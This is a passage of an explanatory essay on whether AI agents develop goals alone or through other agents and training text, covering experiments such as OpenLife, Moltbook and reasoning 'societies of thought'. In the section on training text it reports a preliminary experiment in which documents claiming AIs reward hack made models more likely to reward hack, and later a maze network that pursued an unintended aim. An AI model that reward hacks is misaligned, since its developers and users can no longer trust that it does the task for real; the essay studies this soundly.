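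The same week shows how much the models relied on people for direction. Two Gemini models were cataloguing what they took to be faults in their computers, but dropped the project when the organiser explained that they were mostly making the errors themselves. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes an earlier free week that the models also spent mostly on such faults. Before another free week, the organiser ruled out bug reports and writing documents. Having company didn't stop the models from repeating the same kind of work. But during the free days in AI Digest's *Holiday*, they wrote a 160-sentence science fiction story together and then planned an event to celebrate another story, which one model could hardly have done alone.

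The longest of these experiments, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. It allows a comparison between solitary and social behaviour in the same agents. Each agent had a long-term memory and a budget, and running out of money counted as death. At first, the agents rarely sent self-started messages, defined as those sent when nobody else had written for 15 minutes. These messages became much more frequent after the researchers deleted a default instruction that said the agents had no independent goals, and told them that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The researchers changed other things too, so they can't say how much of the activity the new description caused.

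The agents' solitary work became more distinctive over time. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another turned its essays into a book and sold a copy for $5. Their messages to each other, however, remained almost impossible to tell apart by content. Solitude therefore made these agents more varied, at least in what they wrote. But most of their ideas were familiar human ones, such as keeping a blog, and one agent built a game largely because a stranger had asked for one. None earned enough to survive, and the researchers eventually gave each $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that is competent at solving the problems it is given is much worse at finding the ones it would need to solve to keep itself going.

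Much larger groups have met on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post. Researchers disagree about how much the agents influenced each other. *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 agents in the site's first month, concludes that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that agents hardly adapted to each other and that their influence on one another didn't last. *Form Without Function* (2026) attributes most of the site's dynamics to the agents' instructions, because posting and voting changed overnight when hard limits in those instructions changed. Moltbook therefore provides little evidence that contact with other agents gives language models new final goals, since agents may seek votes only because their instructions mention them.

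### What the training text supplies

Even a language model that is completely alone has already done a great deal of social learning. It first learned to predict text that people wrote, and developers then adjusted it, partly according to which answers people prefer. Its isolation is like that of a castaway, who learned from other people before being cut off from them.

Some evidence suggests that models pick up goals from the text they read. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) discusses a preliminary experiment in which reading documents that claimed AI systems tend to reward hack made models more likely to do it. Kokotajlo connects this with the theory that a model first learns to imitate many kinds of character and that later training fixes one of them in place. If that is right, an AI might get some of its goals from science fiction about AIs. It is not yet known whether further reinforcement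 learning would remove this influence.

The projects that models choose also look borrowed from the text they were trained on. In *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, the software engineer changkun repeatedly started fresh coding agents without a goal. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app. Both are standard exercises for people learning to program. The experiment was informal and can't separate the effect of the text from that of later training.

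Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one from before and one from after the later training, which included human preferences and safety examples. The earlier version, which had only learned to predict text, scored within the usual human range on three of the four scales and just below it on the other. The later version rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. These are opinions rather than goals, but they show two ways people can influence a model that has never met anyone: through the text it learns to predict and through the later training.

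Training makes it hard to interpret what a language model does when left without a task. If the model invents an algorithm, it may be imitating the many people who have written about doing so. If it does nothing, developers may have trained it to wait for instructions. A better experiment would train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories and essays about machines with goals. Giving both models Szeider's prompt would show how much those stories and essays matter, although both would still have learned about human goals from the rest of the text.

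### Several voices in one model

A solitary language model may also create a kind of company for itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) analyses the reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out before they answer. Another language model identified distinct voices in this reasoning, and they differed more in personality and expertise than those in models without reasoning training.

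*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses the same research and adds that these conversational habits became more common when models were rewarded only for correct answers. Encouraging this internal conversation also made the models more accurate. The paper concludes that training led the models to rediscover that good reasoning is a social process, even within a single mind.

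If so, isolation might be harder to achieve than it seems. Davidson thought a creature could not have the idea of being wrong without someone else to disagree with, and a model that argues with itself appears to supply that disagreement. But the models in this research had already learned from people's arguments in text, so the reward may only have strengthened an existing habit. A reader looking for voices might also mistake one thinker's change of mind for a conversation between two people. Systems can also correct themselves without anything like a conversation, as AlphaZero does when it improves on its first guesses.

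The voices also discuss how to answer a question that someone else has asked. To test for goals, the experiment would have to give the model no set question and check whether a model with many voices proposed more things to do, and kept doing them for longer, than a model with one.

### What would isolation in origin require?

No language model can originate in isolation, because it learns from text that people wrote. Deleting every mention of people would still leave data shaped by their choices. For a table of rainfall, someone decided that rain was worth measuring and where to put the gauge. Photographs of a forest show birds, paths and whatever else the photographer found interesting. Even a programming language reflects what its designers expected others to do with it.

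The training data would have to come from a world without agents, such as a simulation of stones, water and wind, recorded without anyone choosing the interesting parts. Kozachek and Srivastava mention OPEn, an existing simulator of a physical world with no task. People would also have to stay out of the later stages, because if engineers trained a hundred versions and kept the one whose behaviour they liked best, their preferences would shape the result even though the data contained no trace of them.

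A model that learned only to predict this world would have no goals, for the same reason that a program that only forecasts storms has none. To develop goals, it would also need a way to act and some reward, ideally one tied to its own upkeep. It would then be a larger version of the solitary learner. It wouldn't understand an instruction to do what it wanted, so researchers would have to infer its goals from its behaviour, as they do with spiders and bees.

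Small systems of roughly this kind already exist, such as the lone agents in Singh and colleagues' search for rewards. Kokotajlo also describes a tiny neural network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers moved it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese and headed for the corner. It had apparently learned an aim its designers hadn't intended, with no human text to copy it from. But the corner was the only new aim it showed, and there is no reason to expect such a small network to design an algorithm about ants.
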